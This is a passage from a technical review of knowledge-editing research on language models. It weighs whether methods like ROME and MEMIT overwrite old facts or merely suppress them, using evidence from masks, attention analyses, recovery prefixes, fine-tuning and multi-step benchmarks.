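| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% | 9.46 → 10.78 → 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% | 7.43 → 7.66 → 7.74 |

Without the mask, the edited models ranked the old object above the new one in at most 7.2 per cent of cases, and in fewer than 1 per cent in most settings. On ten relations not used in training, the ROME mask reversed 77 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in LLaMA-3.2.

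A result of 59 per cent is weak, because a model that knew nothing about Curie and guessed between the two elements would prefer "radium" about half the time. Even a perfect reversal may fall well short of 100 per cent. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that, for facts from CounterFact and a similar collection, unedited GPT-J preferred the new object in 21 per cent of cases. If GPT-2 XL is similar, 82 per cent is about as high as one could expect.

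The results on unseen edits are the strongest part of this evidence because the mask can't contain the old objects of facts it wasn't trained on. Whatever makes "radium" the more likely answer again must still be somewhere in the edited model's weights.

### Whether the edit overwrote anything

*One Mask to Rule Them All* concludes that ROME and MEMIT suppress retrieval of old facts rather than overwrite them. The reversals support this for the model as a whole, since the old answer evidently survives in some form, but they don't show that the edited matrix still holds it. If the model stores the link to radium in several layers, as the redundant paths in unedited models suggest, ROME could completely replace one copy and the mask could still recover "radium" from another.

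The surviving copy could also be in the edited matrix, even after a genuine replacement. Suppose ten weights of 1 each add up to a score of 10 for "radium", and an edit subtracts 20 from one of them. The total is now −10, so the matrix no longer favours "radium" for Curie's key. But the other nine weights are intact, and setting the altered weight to zero would bring the score back to 9. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to cancel the edited layer's entire output at Curie's name. If the model then produced "radium", the surviving copy would have to be elsewhere.

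The appendix reports a result close to the ten-weight example. Zeroing the 30 per cent of weights with the largest ROME changes reversed over 90 per cent of edits in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2, which is unsurprising because it removes most of the edit. The learned mask needs to remove only a third as many weights, but it seems to work differently, since only 18 per cent of the weights it removes are ones that ROME changed a lot. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of ROME's change is 18.47 for the whole matrix and 1.85 at the masked positions. If these are ordinary norms, whose squares add up, the mask removes about 1 per cent of the edit.

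The mask must therefore act mainly by removing weights that the edit hardly touched, which counteracts the edit instead of undoing it. The MEMIT results also suggest this. MEMIT had spread its change over five layers in GPT-2 XL, but the mask covered only the last. Removing that layer's share would still leave most of the change, yet the mask reversed 74 per cent of unseen edits. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text than the edit had in four of the six settings. The experiment therefore shows that a second intervention can outweigh the first by using a direction that many edits share.

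The paper reports no random mask of the same size, which would show how many edits are reversed by damaging any tenth of the matrix. Some of its other controls partly fill this gap. Removing whole columns, chosen by their size or activity, reversed 90 per cent of edits only after 90 to 100 per cent of the weights were gone, and the share of edits reversed rose roughly in proportion to the number of columns removed. Removing individual weights, chosen by their size after the edit, reached the same reversal rate with about 40 per cent of the weights gone in GPT-2 XL and 50 per cent in LLaMA-3.2. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the reversals the mask produces by removing 10 per cent.

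The mask's zeros are also spread unevenly across the matrix's 1,600 output dimensions in GPT-2 XL. Most dimensions keep over 90 per cent of their weights, but one loses 74.6 per cent. In the dimensions that lose most, the edit had pushed the residual stream away from its normal course, and the mask moves it back. This fits a shared mechanism, which the paper identifies as over-attention.

### Over-attention

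In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layer that ROME edits normally adds 0.13 points to the original object. After the edit, it adds 4.55 points to the new object, and attention contributes much more in the layers that follow. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer changes modestly, but attention contributes far more than usual in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produces smaller changes at each edited layer and a similar rise in attention's contribution in later layers. The mask removes the late attention peaks in both models. In LLaMA-3.2, it also removes a peak in MLP layers 20 to 22, so the attention probably caused that peak.

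*One Mask to Rule Them All* interprets this reliance on late attention as a sign that the edit hijacks attention. But ordinary recall also relies on late attention, and it still would if an edit changed only the stored fact. The reliance would be evidence of a different kind of retrieval only if it were abnormally high, and judging that requires a fair baseline.

The unedited model is a questionable baseline because its answers had much lower probabilities. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original objects a mean probability of 0.045, while the ROME-edited model gave the new objects 0.87, a difference of roughly 5 in log-odds. Some components have to produce that increase however the edit works. A better comparison would use facts that the unedited model already answers with a probability near 0.87. If attention contributes as much to those answers as to the edited ones, the edit has stored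 the new fact very strongly, but the model retrieves it normally.

For LLaMA-3.2, the mean probabilities are 0.000025 for original objects and 0.0002 for edited ones. ROME usually raises the new object's probability close to 1, so 0.0002 is surprisingly low. The measurement may have used a different token from the one the model produces, such as the same word without the space before it. If so, the attention curves for this model would also be less reliable.

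The paper also notes that later MLP layers follow similar curves for edited and original facts, and concludes that these layers still process the original knowledge. But a clean replacement should also produce these curves, because the layers would now treat "neon" as they used to treat "radium".

Wang and colleagues measured the attention weights directly, which let them distinguish a change in attention from a stronger signal. They used prompts that mention the edited subject but ask about something else. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for instance, GPT-J may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". The new object tended to be more probable on such prompts when the attention weights had shifted more, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 on two sets of prompts. The size of the edited vector was a worse predictor, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.31.

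The researchers then copied the attention weights from the unedited model into ten consecutive layers of the edited one. This lowered the probability of the new object, a wrong answer on these prompts, by 54 per cent on one set of prompts and 90 per cent on the other. The information at the edited name was the same as before the swap, so the difference came from how much the model attended to it. ROME therefore changes how the model retrieves information, at least on prompts where the edited fact shouldn't matter.

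### Whether edits need it

To test whether edits depend on over-attention or only produce it as a side effect, *One Mask to Rule Them All* keeps the mask active while ROME makes its edits. ROME's success rate falls from 98 to 38 per cent, with similar drops across relations. The paper infers that edits need the mechanism that the mask disables.

In the experiment, ROME's edits often fail when the mask is present, but the mask also interferes with ROME's calculation. ROME computes its change assuming that the whole matrix will act on the key. With a tenth of the entries fixed at zero, the matrix may not return the value that ROME chose. The mask also came from training the model to prefer old objects to new ones, so it works against any edit of this type. The success of 38 per cent of the edits also suggests that over-attention is not strictly necessary.

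Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether edits need excess attention to the subject, by changing how ROME searches for its new value v\*. They added a penalty for heads that attend to the edited subject more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. In GPT-J, success fell only from 99.88 to 99.76 per cent on the edited prompts and from 99.58 to 96.36 per cent on rephrased prompts, though the search needed up to 80 steps instead of 20. So edits can still work when the search discourages excess attention. The penalty removed only some of the damage to other facts about the subject. When asked about these, the model preferred the correct answer in 80 per cent of cases before any edit, 12 per cent after an edit without the penalty, and 28 per cent after an edit with it.

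A smaller experiment on 100 facts in GPT-2 XL prevented the search from using the attention weights. The weights could still change as a by-product, but the search could no longer direct those changes towards its goal. For about half the facts, the new object still reached a probability above 0.95. In 71 per cent of the remaining cases, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one.

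| Facts | Search for the new value | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to edit | Ordinary ROME | 100.0% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Easy to edit | Attention weights excluded | 100.0% | 91.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard to edit | Ordinary ROME | 98.4% | 90.9% | 9.0% |
| Hard to edit | Attention weights excluded | 71.4% | 77.2% | 37.7% |

The last column covers prompts about other subjects that follow a statement of the edited fact. Facts that were hard to edit without the attention weights also showed the largest shifts in attention under ordinary ROME (correlation 0.75). Wang and colleagues suggest that ROME takes a shortcut by making the subject's vector attract attention. Their results support this for the hard facts. For the rest, the search uses the shortcut when it is available but can succeed without it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that edits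 in general work because of over-attention.

### The same pattern without a change of weights

*The Anatomy of an Edit* applies the log-probability measure to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B after edits by four methods. For each method, it compares about 50 successful edits with about 50 failed ones, using only facts the unedited model had right. It finds that attention and MLP layers in the middle of the network both reduce the probability of the old object, in addition to the support that later attention gives the new one, as mentioned earlier. The MLP layers give the new object modest support in LLaMA2-7B and almost none in GPT-2 XL.

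The word "suppress" can mislead here, because the paper reports a difference between two models. If an attention head used to add 2 points to the score for "radium" and now adds nothing, it contributes less to "radium" but doesn't lower its score. A head that reads a replaced fact would show the same pattern, adding less to the old object and more to the new one. Because probabilities sum to one, a higher score for the new object also automatically lowers the old object's probability, which adds to the apparent suppression.

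In-context editing, one of the four methods, changes no weights and instead puts the new fact into the prompt, along with 16 worked examples. The stored link to radium is therefore intact, and the model has to get "neon" from the prompt through attention. Yet the paper finds broadly the same pattern as for ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning. Late attention promotes the new answer when an edit succeeds, whether or not the weights have changed, so this promotion can't show what ROME did to the stored fact.

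The measurements only describe contributions, but the paper also tests an intervention called MEGA. It leaves the weights unchanged and alters activations while the model runs, whenever a separate detector classifies the prompt as concerning the edited fact. In GPT-2 XL, altering the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new object for 98 per cent of the edited prompts. Altering the MLP outputs in the same layers did so for 3 per cent, and altering attention in layers 0 to 16 for less than 1 per cent. Altering late attention can therefore control the answer without changing the stored fact. This doesn't show that ROME works the same way, for the same reason that a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored.

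### When the prompt names the old object

Late attention can also carry the old object after an edit. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new object on ordinary prompts but returns to the old one after certain prefixes. Their prefixes were a short Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object repeated several times, and a question about the old fact. For Curie, the question would be "Is radium the element that Marie Curie discovered?", followed by the usual prompt.

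With the Wikipedia prefix, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct went back to its old answer in 55 per cent of cases after ROME, 53 per cent after MEMIT and 73 per cent after AlphaEdit. Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (a method that trains a second network to produce weight changes) had already gone back to its old answer, so these figures don't measure how often edits fail in general.

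To find out where the old object came from, researchers ran the edited model with and without a prefix and copied single vectors from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Copying the early-layer vector at the end of the subject's name made the new object less probable, but the old object still ranked below it at that position, so the prefix had not rebuilt the old fact there. Copying the vector at the last position in the later layers made the old object more probable than the new one.

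The old object probably came from a few attention heads in late layers, whose outputs favoured it when projected through the output matrix. When Xie and colleagues switched these heads off in the ROME-edited LLaMA model, the old object's probability fell from 57 to 36 per cent and the new object's rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Across three models and two editing methods, switching off such heads lowered the old object's probability by 16 to 25 percentage points. The old object usually remained more probable than the new one, so other components were also involved.

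They went one step further and decomposed the heads' output matrices. A head's output matrix W_O can be written as a sum of simple parts, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, so for an input x the head writes

W_O x = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …, with λᵢ = σᵢvᵢᵀx

Each uᵢ is a fixed direction in the weights, and the input determines how much it contributes. In four of the six heads examined in the ROME-edited LLaMA model, combining the most important 5 per cent of directions put the old object among the top five tokens in 51 to 64 per cent of cases, and the new object in at most 6 per cent. Xie and colleagues describe these directions as encoding the original knowledge, but they selected them for their effect on the old object's probability, which partly explains this result. Removing the directions during a run, which lowered the old object's probability by 5 to 9 points, gives better evidence.

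The result is hard to interpret because all the prefixes name the old object. A head that copies words from earlier in the prompt would produce "radium" whether or not the model still links it to Curie. A prefix naming an element she had nothing to do with, such as argon, could test this. If the model then answered "argon" just as often, copying would explain the reversions. If only "radium" had this effect, a surviving link would be more likely.

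An additional experiment on unlearning is less affected by this problem. Xie and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct to forget facts about chosen people, then searched for token strings that made it give the forgotten answers. The answers again appeared in late attention heads, and removing the top 10 per cent of directions lowered their mean probability from 54 to 29 per cent. The experiment used only 50 prompts, and its unlearning method was cruder than ROME.

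Together with the studies of over-attention, these results suggest that the late heads handle an object in much the same way wherever it comes from. They carry the new object when the edited name supplies it, and the old one when a prefix brings it back. A general readout mechanism would behave this way, so heavy information flow through these heads is poor evidence that an edit has created a special path.

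### Models that read in both directions

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* studied the mask-filling diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Each position in these models can use text on both sides, so the vector at Curie's name can depend on a relation mentioned after it. The paper traced facts by masking the subject, then restoring parts of the original run. In LLaDA, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered 78 per cent of the lost probability, restoring the attention of layer 0 recovered 24 per cent, and restoring both recovered 94 per cent.

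Attention in layer 0 mostly moves information about the relation's wording to the subject's position. The layer kept 84 per cent of its effect when the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation words, and 21 per cent when they could attend only to each other. The early MLP layers therefore receive a key that combines "Curie" with "discovered". When the prompt shows the object and masks the subject, the same happens at the object's position. In these models, attention helps form the key before the lookup, so retrieval begins earlier than in the three-step account.

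An edit has to match this more specific key. The paper's method, Multi-View Edit, rewrites early MLP weights and leaves attention unchanged. It averages the key over versions of the sentence with different words masked, finds one value that works for all of them, and adds a separate key and value for questions in the reverse direction. The paper then measures how strongly a question triggers the edit by its whitened similarity to the edited key, as Yan and colleagues did for ROME. Here are the results for reversed questions in LLaDA:

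| Edit | Trigger strength | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% |
| Forward key only | 0.08 | 22.5% |
| Forward and reverse keys | 0.56 | 42.0% |
| Both, averaged over masked versions | 0.61 | 63.2% |

With only a forward key, the edit hardly acts on reversed questions. The new value never enters the stream, which explains the failure without assuming that the value is suppressed or that a surviving copy of the old fact overrides it. In the last two rows, trigger strength rises by only 0.05 but accuracy rises by 21 points, so accuracy depends on more than how strongly a question triggers the edit. A value that fits many versions of the sentence evidently works better once the edit is triggered. Prompts about other subjects triggered the edit at a strength of only 0.03.

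These gains carried over less well to free-form answers. After Multi-View Edit, LLaDA gave at least partly correct answers to 26 per cent of the rephrased questions it had answered wrongly before the edit, and Dream to 39 per cent. The study doesn't compare the contributions of later attention layers before and after an edit, so it is still unknown whether over-attention also occurs in diffusion models.

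## Whether the old fact can be recovered after an edit

If an edit leaves the link from Curie to radium somewhere in the weights, some change to the edited model or its input should make it answer "radium" again. Researchers have tried altering the edited weights, adding something to the input, and training or editing the model further. Recovering the old answer is evidence of a surviving link only if the researcher's change did not itself supply that answer.

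### What a recovery can prove

If an editor has replaced W with W + ΔW, subtracting ΔW brings back the original model and, with it, "radium". This would happen whatever the edit had done to the stored fact, so it provides little evidence about what the edited model retains. A method that estimates ΔW and removes most of it has the same weakness, because it partly restores the original weights.

Changing only the input is a stricter test. The edited weights stay fixed, so "radium" has to come from them or from the added input. A prefix that names radium is therefore no evidence that the weights still store it. But a single prefix that recovers 1,000 facts that nobody used in choosing it can't contain the individual answers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, a 16-token prefix carries at most 250 bits, or a quarter of a bit per fact. It could still carry a general preference,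 such as for the most common answer to each kind of question.

Even a clean recovery of the old fact would show only that the old link survives for other keys or elsewhere in the model. After a ROME edit, the matrix returns Wk + r(gᵀk) for a key k, which replaces the old value at the edited key but not necessarily at others. If extra input shifts the key at Curie's name until gᵀk is close to zero, the matrix returns roughly Wk, its output before the edit. The model might then output "radium" even though the edit replaced the value at the edited key. A failed recovery shows less, since a better search might have succeeded.

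### Reversing the weight change

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reversed ROME edits without using the original weights. They split the edited matrix into simple parts, as Xie and colleagues did with attention heads, and deleted the largest ones. ROME's change is a single part of this kind, and often a large one. In GPT-2 XL, the largest part of the edited matrix was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several parts.

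The table shows the results for 310 edits, with about the best number of deletions for each model.

| Model | Parts deleted | Still gives the new object | Same next token as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 1.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 2.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 6.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 26.1% | 62.9% |

Removing the new object was easier than restoring the old behaviour. In GPT-J, about 18 per cent of the prompts produced neither the new object nor the original output. The last column overstates how many facts the repair recovered, because it compares only the first token. For the prompt "Malha, in", the unedited GPT-J continued with "the state of São" and the repaired model with "the north of the country". This counts as a success because both begin with "the".

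Youssef and colleagues also trained one layer of the model to name the new object from an edited matrix, without the question. The model named it correctly for 91 to 99 per cent of ROME edits, and nearly as often for relations that were not in the training data. The edited matrix evidently contains enough information to identify the new object ("neon"), but this test doesn't show whether the old one ("radium") can be recovered.

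In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits, then tried to undo 50 of them and keep the rest by shrinking selected entries within the largest parts of the matrix. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, the model's next token for the reversed facts matched the unedited model's in 96 per cent of cases, up from 21 per cent. For the 50 edits they wanted to keep, it matched the edited model's in 74 per cent. The method worked less well with MEMIT in Llama 3 8B, where the two figures were 59 and 55 per cent.

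For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit the same 50 facts back, which gave 85 per cent on both measures in GPT-2 XL. The return of an old answer therefore does not show whether a method has removed the edit or written the old answer in again. The shared mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All* also changes weights, so its reversals are similarly ambiguous.

### Recovery through the input alone

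In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) kept the edited weights fixed. Their method, MEMENTO, puts 16 trained vectors before the question, where the model would normally receive token vectors. They trained only these vectors, using 1,000 edited facts, and rewarded the model for preferring the old objects and for predicting much as it did before the edit. They then tested the same vectors on 1,000 held-out edited facts. A second version of MEMENTO uses a fixed string of text instead of trained vectors.

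The experiment tested five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, PRUNE and CoME. Between 85 and 97 per cent of the edits to the held-out facts succeeded. Baser and colleagues counted a fact as recovered if the model's top next token matched the unedited model's. By this measure, the trained vectors recovered 80.07 per cent of facts on average, and the text recovered 49.0 per cent. The table gives the averages over the five methods, with the shared mask for comparison.

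| Model | Trained vectors | Text | Shared mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.6% | 52.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-J | 79.2% | 48.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 83.4% | 46.2% | 66.8% |

Changing the input worked as well as changing the weights, or nearly as well, in GPT-2 XL, and better in the other two models. Prefixes trained on models edited with one method also worked on models edited with another, recovering 78.5 per cent on average. This transfer is less surprising given that all five methods, which did not include ROME, compute keys and values as MEMIT does and change the same layers. In earlier work that they cite, Baser and colleagues brought back pre-edit answers just by splitting a question into different tokens, though this took a separate search for each fact.

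The 80.07 per cent measures how often the unedited model's answer came back, whether or not that answer was correct, so it isn't the share of old facts recovered. In a separate test of recall, the unedited GPT-2 XL answered only 21.7 per cent of prompts correctly, GPT-J 33.0 per cent and Llama 3 52.8 per cent. The examples from that test are factual prompts of the same kind. If the held-out facts were about as hard, many of the matches must have restored a wrong answer or an uninformative word such as "the". A figure covering only the facts that the unedited model answered correctly would be more useful, but Baser and colleagues don't report one.

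### What the prefix changes inside the model

To find out how the prefix works, Baser and colleagues first measured ‖ΔWk‖, the size of what the edit adds at the end of the subject's name, in the MEMIT-edited models. Adding the prefix reduced its sum over the edited layers by 82 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 87 per cent in GPT-J and 64 per cent in Llama 3. The weights had not changed, so the prefix must have altered the keys, and the model largely avoided the edit. The formula for ROME allows this limited kind of recovery.

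Avoiding the edit can't be the whole explanation, because the fall was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover. Perhaps the prefix failed on those facts because the altered key no longer matched the old link either.

They also read the old object's probability from the residual stream at each layer. Without the prefix, the old object became less likely in the later layers. With the prefix, it became likely at about the same stage as in the unedited model, and its final probability was higher than in that model. This resembles normal recall, but a prefix that only made the model more likely to name a plausible object could also raise the probability late in the network.

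The third comparison gave the same prefix to the edited and unedited models. At the last position in the final layer, the cosine similarity between their vectors rose from 0.80 to 0.993 in GPT-2 XL, from 0.68 to 0.991 in GPT-J and from 0.66 to 0.987 in Llama 3. Adding the same component to two vectors can raise their cosine similarity without changing the difference between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of zero, but adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995. If the prefix adds a large common component, part of the rise may come from that. Measuring how similar the vectors for two different facts become under the prefix would give a suitable baseline. Baser and colleagues say that their analyses do not establish a causal mechanism.

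### Retained facts or likely answers

The prefixes also helped unedited models. A language model acting as judge rated 35.8 per cent of their answers as correct without a prefix and 55.1 per cent with one, a relative gain of 53.9 per cent. Under a stricter test, which requires the expected answer at the start of the reply, 21.1 per cent were correct without a prefix and 50.9 per cent with one.

Part of this gain comes from the form of the answer. The gap between the two tests shrank from about 15 points to 4, evidently because the prefix led the models to name the object at once instead of starting with a phrase like "the city of". But the judge's score also rose, even though the judge accepted answers that came later in the reply. The prefix may help models recall facts that they encode but don't normally produce, as Baser and colleagues suggest, or it may make them favour likely answers.

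Suppose 40 per cent of the questions about people's mother tongues have the answer "French". A prefix that made the model output "French" every time would score 40 per cent on them without using any stored fact about a particular person. The model could do better by predicting the language from the name, since someone called Danielle Darrieux probably speaks French. The old link would not have to survive the edit in either case.

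The prefix can't have memorised the answers to the test facts, because those facts played no part in training. It also didn't need to be trained against the new objects. When Baser and colleagues removed the part of the training that ranks old objects above new ones, recovery hardly changed, at 81 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 77.5 per cent in GPT-J and 83 per cent in Llama 3. These results are consistent with the prefix improving factual answers in general, whether by better recall or better guessing.

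Baser and colleagues also report no controls with invented subjects, about whom the model can't know anything, or with one subject swapped for another. They don't say how often the most common object for each relation would have been right. An untrained prefix would be another useful control, because Yan and colleagues found that ordinary text in front of a subject can change its key considerably. As a side effect, the trained prefix almost doubled GPT-J's perplexity on unrelated text, though it raised Llama 3's by only 7 per cent.

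Some information about individual subjects probably survives. The prefix is the same for every question, so any accuracy beyond what guessing without the subject would achieve has to come from the subject's name and the weights. With one of the prefixes, the unedited Llama 3 answered 77.3 per cent of questions correctly, which would be high for guesses based only on the relation. For the edited models, MEMENTO is good evidence that much of their former behaviour can be recovered, but it doesn't reliably show how many individual facts remain.

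### How edits survive further training

Fine-tuning an edited model on unrelated data tests the edit without steering the model towards the old answer. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their models on true facts of the same kind. If an edit only masks an intact link to the old object, fine-tuning that weakens the edit should bring the old object back.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, changed 50 facts that a model recalled well and tracked 100 other facts from its original training for comparison. They removed text related to either group from the fine-tuning data. The table shows how many facts Llama 3 8B still gave after fine-tuning on instructions and responses. MALMEN, like MEND, trains a second network to calculate the weight changes.

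| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Pretrained facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The pretrained facts had already fallen from 100 to about 80 per cent after the edit, before the fine-tuning began, so the fine-tuning removed almost none of them. MALMEN's edits fell from 100 per cent during the fine-tuning, even though the two figures in the last row are nearly equal.

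In GPT-2 XL, facts edited with ROME survived fine-tuning less well than pretrained facts, even though the new objects had an average probability above 99 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for pretrained answers. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only five neighbouring layers at a time, edits suffered most if those layers included the edited one, while the choice of layers made little difference to pretrained facts. They infer that an edit is concentrated in one place and that pretrained knowledge is more widely distributed. If so, ROME stores a new fact differently from the way training does, even when both produce the right answer.

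The old objects rarely returned after fine-tuning. GPT-2 XL originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft", at a probability of 26 per cent. ROME changed this to "Apple", at 99 per cent. After two rounds of fine-tuning on general web text, the top three answers were "Intel", "Nokia" and "Google". Related terms like these usually replaced lost edits. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the previous knowledge.

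This result may be compatible with MEMENTO's, although the two seem to conflict. ROME replaces the value returned for the edited key. Fine-tuning can change the later layers until they no longer produce "Apple" from the new value, without restoring the old value. The new value may still mark the subject as the product of some technology company, which would explain "Intel". MEMENTO's prefix instead shifts the key, so the edit has less effect and the old association can influence the output again. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments used different editing methods. One could test it by adding a recovery prefix to a model that has lost its edits through fine-tuning.

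*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) found similar losses across 254 combinations of model, data, editing method and fine-tuning method. For edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on a question-answering dataset, fine-tuning all the weights reduced efficacy by 38 per cent on average. LoRA, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix, reduced it by 29 per cent. The losses varied widely between models, and fine-tuning all the weights reduced efficacy by under 5 per cent in GPT-J and about 74 per cent in Llama 2.

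When fine-tuning removed an edit, the old answer didn't reliably return. A model that originally said Laurent Cars worked in Paris said Philadelphia after an edit and London after fine-tuning. But in another example, about the television programme *Savdhaan India*, the answer changed from India to Poland after the edit and returned to India after fine-tuning.

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned different layers of Llama 2 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. Before fine-tuning, the model preferred the new object to the old one in every case. This fell to 91 per cent when they fine-tuned all layers, 58 per cent when they fine-tuned only the edited layers, and 60 per cent when they fine-tuned only the other layers. The drop to 60 per cent is surprising if the edit depends only on the edited layers, and it differs from Wen and Zhang's results with ROME. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer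 layers forces larger changes in each. Changing the layers before or after an edit can also alter its key or how the model reads its value.

A preference of around 60 per cent is close to chance, so we can't infer from it what happened to the old facts. A model that kept half the edits and reverted on the other half would score about the same.

### Erased facts after later edits

Further editing can also make an erased fact more probable again. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested AI Engram, a method that removes the weight components attributed to a concept and, unlike ROME, does not insert a new object. Schessl first erased the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris in three small models, then a fact about the Colosseum and one about insulin. After each step, he measured the model's loss on the Eiffel Tower answer, which is higher when the answer is less probable.

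| Model | Before erasure | After erasure | After both later edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.09 | 13.20 | 9.88 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.05 | 8.91 | 4.85 |

The third model, TinyLlama-1.1B, showed only a weak change, but its loss on the fact was already high before erasure (about 6). In the other two, the later edits partly undid the erasure. For Qwen2-0.5B, the losses correspond to per-token probabilities of 95 per cent before erasure, 0.01 per cent after it and 0.8 per cent at the end. The later edits made the answer about 58 times as likely, but it was still very improbable.

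Schessl attributes the change to connections between concepts in the weights, through which one edit can restore part of what another removed. General damage to the model may also explain it. These models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, so spreading probability evenly across them would give a loss of about 11.9. After the first erasure, Qwen3-0.6B had a higher loss than this, meaning it assigned the right answer a lower probability than an even spread would. Damage that flattened its predictions would reduce that loss without restoring any link to Paris. In Qwen2-0.5B the final loss is well below 11.9, but a damaged model might also favor common words such as "Paris". Scores for other cities on the same question would help to distinguish these explanations.

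The experiment used six facts, one main sequence of edits and no repeated runs, in models with at most 1.1 billion parameters. Schessl states these limits and doesn't claim that the result applies to other editing methods. Testing whether the result holds for ROME or MEMIT would require repeating the recovery tests after each new batch of edits.

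## Tests of whether an edit reaches rephrasings and inferences

Researchers use recovery tests to look for the old fact in an edited model. They can also test for the new fact by asking questions that depend on it, since an edit that changes only the stored fact should change every such answer. If an answer doesn't change, either the old link from Curie to radium survives somewhere the model retrieves from when it answers that question, or the question never leads the model to the new link.

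Changed answers to related questions don't prove that an edit changed the stored fact, because a model can reason from a fact that its weights don't hold. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, compared methods that change weights with in-context editing, which only adds the new fact to the prompt. In-context editing scored best on their benchmark.

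### One edit, several tests

Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits with questions about facts up to two steps away from the edited one. Some edits are recent changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Others attach a false object to a randomly chosen subject or to a popular one. The table shows the main tests of propagation for the Curie edit.

| Test | Question for the edited model | Answer if the edit has spread |
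|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt (CounterFact) | Marie Curie is known for discovering the element … | neon |
| Another name for the subject (RippleEdits) | The element that Maria Skłodowska discovered is … | neon |
| A further step from the new object (RippleEdits, MQuAKE) | The chemical symbol of the element that Marie Curie discovered is … | Ne |
| A step that leads to the subject (RippleEdits, MQuAKE) | The element that Pierre Curie's wife discovered is … | neon |
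| Reversed question | Neon was discovered by … | Marie Curie |
| Other objects of the same relation (RippleEdits) | Marie Curie also discovered … | polonium |
| Free-form answer (QAEdit) | Which element did Marie Curie discover? | a reply that names neon |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the edited fact but did poorly on most of the other criteria. Larger models handled the consequences of edits better, and edits to popular subjects led to more logical errors. The researchers had expected popular subjects to be harder because more of a model's other facts depend on them.

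RippleEdits scores can mislead when used to compare methods, because they cover only edits that pass an initial check. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* ran 100 edits under each of several conditions, and between 18 and 99 of them counted towards a given score. A method that passes the check on 18 easy edits and answers 80 per cent of the follow-up questions would score higher than one that passes on 99 and answers 50 per cent, even though it propagated only about 14 edits and the other about 50.

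Reversed questions are a weak test of whether an edit changed the stored fact. RippleEdits includes a version for symmetric relations. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so they will probably fail this test even when they have fully replaced the forward link. Unedited models have trouble with reversed questions too. The edit to Curie also leaves the correct reversed answer unclear, because it doesn't specify whether Ramsay still discovered neon.

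### Two-step questions

*MQuAKE* tests chains of two to four facts, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. In one example, the unedited chain runs from the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E*, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Because Watt worked for the university, the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator should now have its headquarters in Beijing.

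The benchmark has 9,218 chains with false edits like these and 1,868 with real changes, such as a new British prime minister. A chain was included only if GPT-J knew every unedited fact in it. Each chain comes with three wordings of the question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly. The experiments with false edits used 3,000 of the chains and edited the facts for one chain at a time. The table gives GPT-J's results. In the last column, the model could write out its reasoning before answering.

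| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every single fact recalled | Chain question answered | Answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
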